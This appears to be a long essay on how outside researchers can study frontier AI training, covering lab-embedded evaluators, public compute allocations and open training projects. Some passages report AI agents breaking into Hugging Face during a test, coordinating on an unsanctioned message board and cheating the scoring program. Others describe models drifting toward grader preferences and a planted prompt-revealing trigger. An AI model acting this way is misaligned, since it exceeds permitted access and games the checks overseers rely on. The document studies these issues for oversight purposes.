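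The study has weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. The evidence comes from five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are good evidence that two leading models of mid-2026 failed at two particular projects, but weaker evidence about what AI companies can do internally.

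Expert time limited the size of the study more than money did. The two main runs together used a little over $2,000 of their model budgets, but each review took days of an expert's time, so the study covered only two papers. A university department may be better able to supply that expertise than computing power.

Even careful tests may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This is again the problem of external validity, and a large query budget does not remove it.

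Sometimes the most useful evidence is a record of what a model did in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood then spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it. An outsider with only Hugging Face's logs could not have reconstructed the agents' messages and reasoning.

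### Repeating an experiment on a closed model

An open-weight model stays the same as long as someone keeps a copy. A company can alter a closed model or its safeguards, or withdraw the model. After that, outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment or add a control that the original researchers overlooked. Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiments on Qwen, which cast doubt on papers that were already public, were possible only because Qwen's weights were still available.

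Even before a company withdraws a model, two groups may be testing different versions of it. Epoch AI ran its Erdős attempts on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which may differ from the version customers use. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, they relaxed some external safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. A customer who ran the same tests with the normal safeguards might have got different results.

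Detailed records reduce the problem. Kapoor and colleagues published all 2.5 billion tokens of their agents' logs, and Epoch AI released the code for its benchmark. Other researchers can use logs to check a conclusion or look for a behaviour that the first team missed, but they can't use them to find out what the model would have done with a different prompt. For that they need the model itself or an open-weight model that behaves similarly, which is what Vetter and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment.

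Tests also change as their problems are solved. Epoch AI (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026. Models trained on text containing those solutions will have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI can correct for this by comparing models only on problems that were unsolved when their training data ended, but this leaves fewer problems for the comparison.

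### How reinforcement learning changes behaviour

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for regular investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to establish the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, because it rewards a model for satisfying whatever program or person grades its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which Apollo found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training progresses.

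Researchers need checkpoints from throughout the reinforcement-learning stage to observe such a change, and they also need to repeat the training with different rewards or tasks to find its cause. At frontier scale, only company staff can do this, so the third premise holds here.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) give an idea of what a systematic study costs even with a small model. They did much of the work at Meta and trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using Nvidia GB200 chips.

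| Part of the study | GPU-hours | Time on four GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| One early comparison run | 3,500 to 4,000 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| One longer comparison run | 16,000 | 5 to 6 months |
| The largest run | 100,000 | nearly 3 years |
| The whole study | more than 400,000 | more than 11 years |

The whole study would cost about $940,000 even at the H100 contract price of $2.35 an hour, and its GB200s are newer, faster chips. Khatri and colleagues write that the need for such large experiments sidelines most academics. But their largest run took only about 0.04% of the chip-hours Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so a well-funded public project could pay for such work.

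They also looked for ways to avoid some of the expense. They found that the share of problems a model solves during reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the share of problems solved after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement.
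- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The ceiling matters because a method that learns quickly may level off at a lower score. Suppose a model starts at 20% and B is 1. One method has a ceiling of 50% and takes 1,000 GPU-hours to get halfway from 20% to its ceiling, while another has a ceiling of 61% but takes 4,000. The first method leads by 35% to 28% after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 53% to 48% after 16,000. A group that could afford only 1,000 GPU-hours per method would choose the wrong one if it compared the scores directly.

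A researcher who fits the curve to the early part of a run may be able to estimate the ceiling and avoid this mistake. For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the result at 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the result at 45,000. These predictions extend to only two to three times the compute used for the fit, while some forecasts of pretraining loss extend to a thousand times or more.

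Some of their findings would be affordable to check. For example, calculating the network's final outputs with 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, apparently because it removed small mismatches between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them. Universities also contribute to this research. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to allocate computing to the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, ran partly on a Carnegie Mellon University cluster.

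But these curves, which predict how many mathematics problems a model will solve, are little help in predicting whether it will start to deceive users or exploit its grader. A small group can look for these behaviours in an open-weight model after a few hundred GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. If the group finds none, they may still appear with longer training, more varied tasks, or a more capable model.

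### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working on its premises. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. The main exceptions are customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may tell the public if it considers the cuts excessive.

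OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

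Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Others doubt that the evaluators will be free to publish what they find. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

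Evaluators' financial and business ties to the companies they assess are another concern. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

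Employees may also hesitate to speak openly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Evaluators who depend on a company for access can still criticise it publicly. METR (2026), appointed to review Anthropic's February risk report, published its view that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the weight Anthropic had placed on a small staff survey. This one case doesn't show how a company would respond to a finding that threatened a major product.

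Under these arrangements, the companies give access to a few organisations they have chosen, and most university researchers will have to rely on those organisations' reports. METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run may show when a behaviour appeared and which rewards the model was receiving at the time. Finding out whether those rewards caused the behaviour would require a second run without them, and OpenAI would have to provide the chips.

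## Public computing for researchers

The sceptic's fourth premise is that academic groups cannot pay for the necessary training runs, alone or together. Governments, universities and donors already pool money for shared machines. The largest award in one British programme gives a project the equivalent of four GPUs running for 40 years, but this is still less than 1% of the computing used in a frontier training run.

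### How an allocation works

The operators of most public machines give time away in allocations, each a fixed number of GPU-hours for one project. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American programme that connects researchers with computers at national centres and private companies. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the process:

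1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, which includes a calculation of the computing the project needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee representing all the suppliers matches successful proposals to machines, and may change the amount.
4. The researcher hears the result within three months, then waits one to three weeks for access.
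5. The team has up to 12 months to use its hours and must make its results public.

Teams with an allocation usually share GPUs through a queue rather than having particular ones reserved. For each job, a team states how many GPUs it needs and for how long, and scheduling software starts the job when enough are free. Canadian researchers without an award can also use the queue, but their jobs have lower priority. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports that many groups get at least as much computing this way as the smallest awards provide. Short jobs that need little hardware start soonest.

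Researchers can also lose their data when a project ends. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, ends their access to their files and may then delete them. This is a serious problem for training experiments, because the checkpoints can be as valuable as the final model. One checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, including the optimizer state, takes up about 100 gigabytes, so a team that saves a hundred of them has to find somewhere else to store 10 terabytes.

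### Which experiments fit the rules

Reviewers want a request they can check. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, describe a request they consider excellent. The applicants knew from earlier work that one training run took about 500 GPU-hours on an A100. They listed 200 runs for four tasks and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip. In a weaker example, the applicants asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cited similar experiments that had taken about 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours but did not explain how they got from those figures to their request.

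The system therefore works well for experiments whose design is settled. A group that has compared two training methods on small models can ask for time to test whether the result holds on larger ones, a check that studies using proxy models need. Allocations also help when a job needs many GPUs at once. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 20 months on four H100s but ten days on 256, using the same number of GPU-hours.

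Exploratory research suits these programs less well. Shao and colleagues could hardly have listed every run for their study of random rewards in a proposal, because each surprising result raised a new question. Delays are also a problem for anyone who wants to study a new model quickly. A NAIRR applicant may wait more than three months, which is close to the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. The requirement to publish may also rule out work whose details would be dangerous to release, such as some research on how models could help attackers.

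NAIRR offers a faster route for researchers who need to test their code or measure how long a run takes. A start-up project lasts up to three months on one machine, and reviewers decide within two weeks. Researchers can then use the measurements in a full proposal. Start-up projects are particularly useful to newcomers, because Michael and Middelkoop list lack of experience at a similar scale as a common reason for rejection.

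### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR pilot with other agencies in January 2024. The pilot offered time on existing federally funded machines, as well as cloud computing, software and access to commercial models. NSF says more than 25 private partners took part. Researchers could request credits to query OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the pilot also supported studies of closed models from outside. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

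CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the machines participating in the pilot in 2024 had a combined speed equal to about 5,000 H100s, but they also served other sciences. AI projects received about 3.3 million hours, some counted per GPU and some per node (a machine that may contain several GPUs). CSET converted most of these hours into 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by assuming that every chip ran at its full rated speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B.

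Those figures are out of date. Summit, a supercomputer in Tennessee, provided 87.5% of the speed and was due to close in October 2024. Dahan and colleagues list newer machines at five centres with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips, as well as many older GPUs. They also list the Nvidia, Amazon and Google cloud services as "on pause".

National machines are open to small institutions, but large research universities use them most. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, about 71% of users of the national resources came from R1 universities, the American category for universities with the most research activity. These users had roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The figures mostly predate the NAIRR pilot, so they don't show whether it changed the pattern.

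The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. The centre will build a single portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. The money does not buy computers or pay for research, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the call for proposals.

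Government Executive (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. But MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that the pilot still lacks permanent status and that senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish it formally. NAIRR has five years of funding for its administration, but its future supply of computing is less certain.

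NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten state and regional hubs. The money will mainly fund coordination, staff development and training. NSF expects states, universities, companies and donors to help provide the machines.

### Britain, Europe and India

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computer. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU similar to the H100. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get time on it through the national research funder, UKRI:

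| Route | GPU-hours | Time limit | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized companies |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Anyone whose project fits the priority areas |

Universities therefore compete with companies for much of the computing time. The largest route also gives priority to projects that use AI in science, including fusion, medicine and materials. A study of how language models behave would have to qualify under the broader heading of AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software.

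The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) requires each applicant to review up to five other applicants' proposals. Anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own application. Reviewers' scores sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority, and a partial lottery helps decide who gets the remaining hours. The government can interrupt a project if it needs the machine for urgent national work, but it promises to give as much notice as it can and help with rescheduling.

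Gateway applicants get a lighter review, also with a partial lottery. Gateway favours people who have not used the service before, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Successful applicants can't postpone the start, so a team whose data or code is late loses part of its three months. Cambridge's Zenith machine, which replaced an older one in October 2026, is available through the same route.

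The European Union's "AI factories" provide publicly owned supercomputers and staff who help people use them. As in Britain, academics share these machines with start-ups and other businesses.

India subsidises GPU time instead of giving researchers a free allocation. Universities, students and start-ups can use a shared facility under the government's IndiaAI Mission. Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told Mint that academia's share of the GPU use and subsidies had been "very small". Universities also told Mint that they need more predictable access for long projects.

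Kakani suggests that every grant from India's national research foundation should include a set number of GPU-hours. British researchers have a similar problem, because an award on Isambard-AI includes no money. A group may win computing time without funds for the researcher who would use it, or a research grant without computing time. In India, Cochin University of Science and Technology rents time on its 24 A100s to researchers elsewhere, and RV University is exploring ways to share equipment with its neighbours.

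### What one project can do with an award

The British open-access call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could provide in a year of continuous use. That would fund 160 projects at the minimum size or five at the maximum. If 40 projects shared it equally, each would get

8,000,000 ÷ 40 = 200,000 GPU-hours

For comparison, four GPUs provide about 35,000 GPU-hours a year. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about 58,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier.

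| Award | GPU-hours | Equivalent time on four GPUs | Number of 7-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway maximum | 10,000 | 3.4 months | 0.2 |
| Open access, 160 equal awards | 50,000 | 1.4 years | 0.9 |
| Open access, 40 equal awards | 200,000 | 5.7 years | 3.4 |
| Open access maximum | 1,400,000 | 40 years | 24 |

Actual use can be much lower. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 projects had used around 100,000 GPU-hours on the machine's first phase since the start of 2025. That is an average of about 1,700 each, or two and a half weeks on four GPUs. These were early projects on an unfinished machine, but the figure suggests that many researchers need only modest amounts of computing.

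A fair comparison of two training recipes might use three random seeds for each. At 7 billion parameters, those six runs take 350,000 GPU-hours. That would be ten years on four GPUs, but it is only a quarter of the largest British award. The fourth premise is therefore false for controlled pretraining experiments of this size if the group wins a large award.

The premise is much closer to the truth at the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took 176 times as many chip-hours as the largest award provides. Isambard-AI would need more than five years to supply that many hours, even if nobody else used it. The British government plans to expand its research computing at least 20-fold by 2030, but companies are expanding theirs too.

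### University consortia and donated computing

American universities and states are also building large machines. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu et al., 2026) describes a ten-year, $457 million NSF facility at the University of Texas at Austin as the largest academic computing commitment in US history. The facility's Horizon supercomputer entered production this year and should offer about 100 times the AI performance of its predecessor, Frontera. However, Frontera was poorly suited to AI, with thousands of ordinary processors and only 360 GPUs.

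Kothari and colleagues, who write for the Boston Consulting Group, say that a large technology company spends $457 million, the facility's ten-year budget, in "a matter of weeks". By their own figures, it would take less than a day on average, because they expect Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to spend almost $785 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or more than $500 million a day each. The facility's budget is also slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the Grok 4 training run.

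Kothari and colleagues nevertheless estimate that about ten universities worldwide could compete with leading companies at the frontier of foundation models. This is hard to believe if competing means training the most capable models, but more plausible if it means contributing ideas about how to train them.

In New York, ten institutions share Empire AI, which has more than $500 million in public and private funding and supports over 320 users on more than 120 projects. A consortium like this gives its members steadier access than a yearly competition, but it doesn't help researchers at other universities. Members also have to replace the hardware, and Kothari and colleagues warn that a $100 million cluster could be obsolete within three years.

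Donations can be larger than government programmes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori have a foundation that buys computing from the cloud company CoreWeave for universities and non-profit research institutes. Observer reports that the foundation had donated $108.3 million worth, according to a filing that Nvidia disclosed in May. At $2.35 to $5.97 per GPU-hour, the range given earlier for contracts and reservations, this would buy 18 to 46 million GPU-hours. Even the lower figure is more than twice the budget of the British open-access call.

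Another cloud company, Voltage Park, pledged one million H100 hours to the NAIRR pilot, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. That would cover about 17 of the 7-billion-parameter runs. But donors can decide which institutions and topics to support, and a research programme that depends on them may have to end if they stop giving or their priorities change.

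### Many small awards or a few large ones

Bajraktari, Mitchell and Rus argued in MIT Technology Review's *Three ways the US could help universities compete with tech companies* (2024) that even a fully funded NAIRR would probably spread its resources thin, and noted a suggestion that it could concentrate on a few selected projects. The choice greatly affects what researchers can do. If 900 teams shared the 8 million British GPU-hours equally, each would get about 8,900, enough to run four GPUs for three months. The same hours could instead support two or three dozen six-run experiments with smaller models, or 137 runs of models with 7 billion parameters.

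The main argument for concentrating compute in fewer, larger awards is that some experiments have a minimum size. A team that needs 58,000 GPU-hours can't get a sixth of the result with 10,000. Small awards also add little to what a typical group already has, apart from the ability to use many GPUs at once. Summit's operators took this view and required applicants to have projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine.

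Concentrating computing time on large projects also has drawbacks. Reviewers may misjudge which projects will be informative. Most of the improvements that Narang and colleagues tested did not work, which is a reason to try many ideas in small experiments before testing one at scale. Reviewers who look for experience with large runs will also favour universities that already have it. Allen and Taufer argue that a healthy field needs research at institutions with different missions and resources.

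Computing power is only weakly linked to citations, which gives some support for spreading computing across more researchers. But citations don't show whether researchers could have done an experiment without a large award.

Programmes can combine both approaches by giving many groups a small award and letting the best-prepared move on to a large one. Under an earlier British scheme, applicants were expected to have used a small Gateway award first, and those who had not would receive their full hours only after a trial month. The UK government wanted proof that the work was feasible and could scale. Starting with a small award keeps large ones from being wasted on untested code and gives reviewers a way to judge newcomers on what they have done.

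### A CERN for AI

Some researchers and politicians want to concentrate resources much further, in an international laboratory modelled on CERN. CERN is the particle-physics centre near Geneva where more than 20 countries pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. An AI equivalent would have enough chips to train very large models, and its scientists would publish what they learned. Outside researchers could study training that only company staff can see today.

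The fourth premise would be weaker if such a laboratory existed, but even a rich one could do few controlled experiments at the frontier. Comparing two runs the size of Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion at Epoch AI's estimate. Running each three times would cost almost $3 billion, not counting staff or preliminary experiments. At the same cost per operation, a run with one-hundredth of the compute would cost about $5 million, so the laboratory could do 200 of them for the price of the two frontier runs. Each would still use about three times as much compute as the Qwen3-8B run, so these smaller runs could test whether findings from academic models hold at a scale that few universities can reach.

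Opponents can point to important differences from physics. An accelerator may remain the best of its kind for decades, whereas AI chips can be out of date in a few years. Companies would keep advancing while governments agreed on a site, a budget and rules for access. The member countries would also have to decide whether to release the most capable models. Publishing the weights would let outsiders repeat the laboratory's work but could also spread dangerous abilities. If the weights stayed secret, outside researchers would depend on the laboratory much as they now depend on companies.

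The comparison with CERN is more convincing for shared results than for a shared machine. Thousands of physicists analyse data from the same collisions, and many research groups could likewise study the checkpoints from one well-documented training run without paying to repeat it.

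## Models trained jointly and in the open

Several groups have trained language models on pooled or donated computing and released the data, code and checkpoints along with the weights, much as CERN shares its collision data. The fourth premise, that academics cannot pay for the necessary training runs even together, is still true at the frontier. Apertus, the most compute-intensive of the projects compared here, used about one seventy-fourth as much compute as Grok 4, but about 135 times what four H100s provide in a year.

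### Five projects compared

BLOOM and Pythia are long out of date, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) names both as forerunners of OLMo, the open model series of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Their figures below come from papers by the BigScience Workshop (2022) and Biderman and colleagues (2023). The last row shows Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, divided by each project's compute.

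| | BLOOM (2022) | Pythia (2023) | Olmo 3 (2025) | Apertus (2025) | Marin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Over 1,000 researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face | EleutherAI, a non-profit group | Ai2, a non-profit institute | Two Swiss universities, the national supercomputing centre and others; about 100 people | Open Athena, a non-profit; ten staff |
| Parameters of the largest model | 176 billion | 12 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion | 535 billion, 23 billion active |
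| Tokens | 366 billion | 300 billion | about 6 trillion | 15 trillion | 18 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 1.1 million | 72,000 | up to 1.2 million | about 6 million | about 1.7 million (estimate) |
| Source of computing | French public grant | Stability AI | Ai2 | Swiss public grant | Huang Foundation |
| Made public | Weights, code, logs, part of the data | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Weights, data scripts, code, checkpoints | Code, data recipe, predictions, live logs |
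| FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 used | 1,300 times as much | 23,000 times as much | 430 times as much | 74 times as much | 200 times as much |

The Apertus team reported its own figures in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The other FLOP figures come from the compute rule. *Olmo 3* reports that its model was trained on a sixth as much text as Qwen 3. Olmo 3's GPU-hours assume that all 1,024 GPUs ran for the full 47 days, and Marin's assume the same speed per chip as the earlier calculations. GPU-hours from 2022 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because the chips differ.

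Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours would cost about $14 million at the one-year contract price of $2.35 an hour, excluding staff, preliminary experiments and lost time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat, with overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That would be 8.8 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the whole budget of the British open-access call.

Apertus used more than twice as much compute as Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022. In July 2026 the Swiss institutions released version 1.5 (CSCS, 2026). According to *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. This brings its total training compute to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

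Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the Marin run finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks before the announced date.

None of these projects could afford to train its largest model several times under different conditions, so their scientific value depends largely on what others can do with a single run.

### What outsiders can study

When a company publishes only a model's weights, outsiders don't know the order of its training documents. The Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same known order. Biderman and colleagues used this order to test whether models are more likely to memorise documents that appear late in training. They found that position made little difference, since memorised passages were spread through the training text about as evenly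 as chance would predict.

Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) later used the public recipe to train 45 more small Pythia models with different starting values and data orders. Bordt and Pawelczyk interpret the results as evidence that pretraining is surprisingly stable under such changes. But their own experiments show that order matters for some purposes. They added faint noise patterns to some training examples, and those added later were easier to detect in the finished model. A model may retain a statistical trace of text seen late in training without being able to recite it.

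Checkpoints and training data together can also show when an ability arises and what it depends on. Biderman and colleagues counted how often the terms in arithmetic and factual questions appeared in Pythia's training text, then tested successive checkpoints. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy became clearly related to these counts only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Finding this required both the checkpoints and the training data. This is a correlation, however, and common terms may differ from rare ones in other ways.

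Open projects also publish their failures, so other groups can learn from them without repeating them. Late in training, the Apertus team switched to 8-bit numbers, which made the run about 26% faster. The loss rose sharply after roughly 300 billion more tokens, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with 16-bit numbers. By the team's throughput figures, the attempt used about 90,000 GPU-hours, or more than two and a half years on four GPUs.

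Marin's 32-billion-parameter model of 2025 had many more sudden jumps in loss than its 8-billion-parameter predecessor. According to Marin's retrospective, some people following the public run thought it was doomed, while others found the jumps acceptable. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that contaminated data and faulty shuffling then spoiled the first cooldown, the final stage of training in which the learning rate falls, and the team had to repeat it.

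Released data can help explain such failures. Bordt and Pawelczyk cite a finding from the OLMo 2 project that individual texts can cause jumps in loss. Because the data and their order are public, another researcher can look up the text the model was training on when the loss jumped, and resume training from an earlier checkpoint without it.

The Apertus team used OLMo 2's data to test its own training recipe. It saved the exact sequences of tokens from the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2's training and trained models of its own design on them, so differences in data could not explain any gain. The model with 1 billion parameters reached OLMo 2's loss with 46% fewer tokens, and the model with 7 billion needed 30% fewer.

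The team trained each model size once, and only through the beginning of training. The saving was smaller in the larger model, so it may shrink further with scale. By the compute rule, the larger test took about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 25 days on four H100s, so a university group could repeat it with several seeds.

Open releases have begun to include reinforcement learning too, and Olmo 3 has checkpoints from this stage. According to Data Phoenix, Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs for the updated Olmo 3.1 Think. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the largest run in Khatri and colleagues' study. Researchers could use checkpoints from such runs to look for the drift towards a grader's preferences that Apollo Research observed at OpenAI, although it may not appear in a model of this size.

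### Testing predictions in public

Marin tests scaling laws on models too large for small groups to train, and publishes its predicted loss before a large run. Its Delphi models, trained with up to 10²³ FLOP, yielded scaling laws that predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, according to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Four H100s can perform one three-hundredth of 10²³ FLOP in about two and a half days.

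The irreducible part of the loss makes this percentage look better too, but publishing the prediction in advance prevents the team from quietly choosing a formula that fits the result. A later mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of its published prediction. Hall wrote in September that the 535-billion-parameter run was also following its forecast.

### Many experiments in one training run

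A shared run is even more useful if researchers can plan experiments before it starts. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments in one run show how to do this:

1. They started from the public recipe for OLMo 2 1B, with the same initial parameters and the same text in the same order.
2. They replaced a small share of the tokens with material for the experiments, mostly scattered evenly through the data.
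3. They trained for 100,000 steps, lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000.
4. For comparison, they took Ai2's own checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it for the last 10,000 steps in the same way, without the insertions.

They therefore had to train the comparison model for only a tenth of a run, because Ai2 had already paid for the rest. The main run took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, that is about $6,800, compared with $68,000 for ten separate runs. On four GPUs, the main run would take one month and ten separate runs would take ten months. The H100s ran at less than half the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, so those calculations may be optimistic for small groups.

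The experiments covered different topics. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted the answers to benchmark questions into the training data. The model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. In another, a program tested the model's knowledge of some invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they appeared in the remaining data. The finished model answered 25% of questions about them correctly.

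They also trained models of other sizes with the same insertions. A planted trigger that made the model reveal its prompt worked even at 179 million parameters, but training on mathematical reasoning problems helped only models with at least 546 million.

Some experiments don't need a comparison model, because the run contains its own controls. Researchers can write 2,000 similar texts and add a random half to the training data. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of training on a text. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference is unlikely to be due to anything else. A privacy test by Steinke and colleagues, which König and colleagues describe, also uses random assignment. Suppose someone uses the model to guess which of 1,000 texts went into the training data. If the model had retained nothing, about 500 guesses would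 be right, with a standard deviation of 16. A score of 600 would be very strong evidence that it had retained something.

Interference between texts can distort this comparison. Suppose training on a text raises the model's score on that text by 10 points and its score on similar omitted texts by 4. The comparison within the run would show an effect of only 6 points. Comparison with a separate model trained without any insertions would show the full 10, which is one reason Bordt and Pawelczyk's comparison model is valuable.

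But that model can't be used to tell whether two experiments affected each other, because it contains neither. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore briefly trained a separate copy of a checkpoint for each experiment, with that experiment's data making up a high share of the tokens, about 1%. After each trial they measured all ten outcomes. In a final trial, they included the data from all ten experiments together.

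To check whether this test could detect interference, the researchers applied it to benchmarks that were likely to affect one another. Training on the answers to ARC's easy questions raised accuracy on its harder ones by 6.2 percentage points. The test detected no such effects among the ten experiments. But short trials could miss interactions that build up slowly, and the test was unsuitable for the experiment on word-for-word memorisation.

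Organisations that pay for large runs may also worry that insertions will make the model worse. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that this worry helps explain why so few open projects include experiments in their training runs. The effect here was small. The modified model answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the comparison model.

Apertus's developers inserted passages from old Project Gutenberg books into its training data between one and 128 times, to measure how repetition affects memorisation. The passages contain about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.016% of the training data. They account for only about 950 GPU-hours of the training run, so researchers could run an experiment on a model with 70 billion parameters for roughly the price of ten days on four GPUs.

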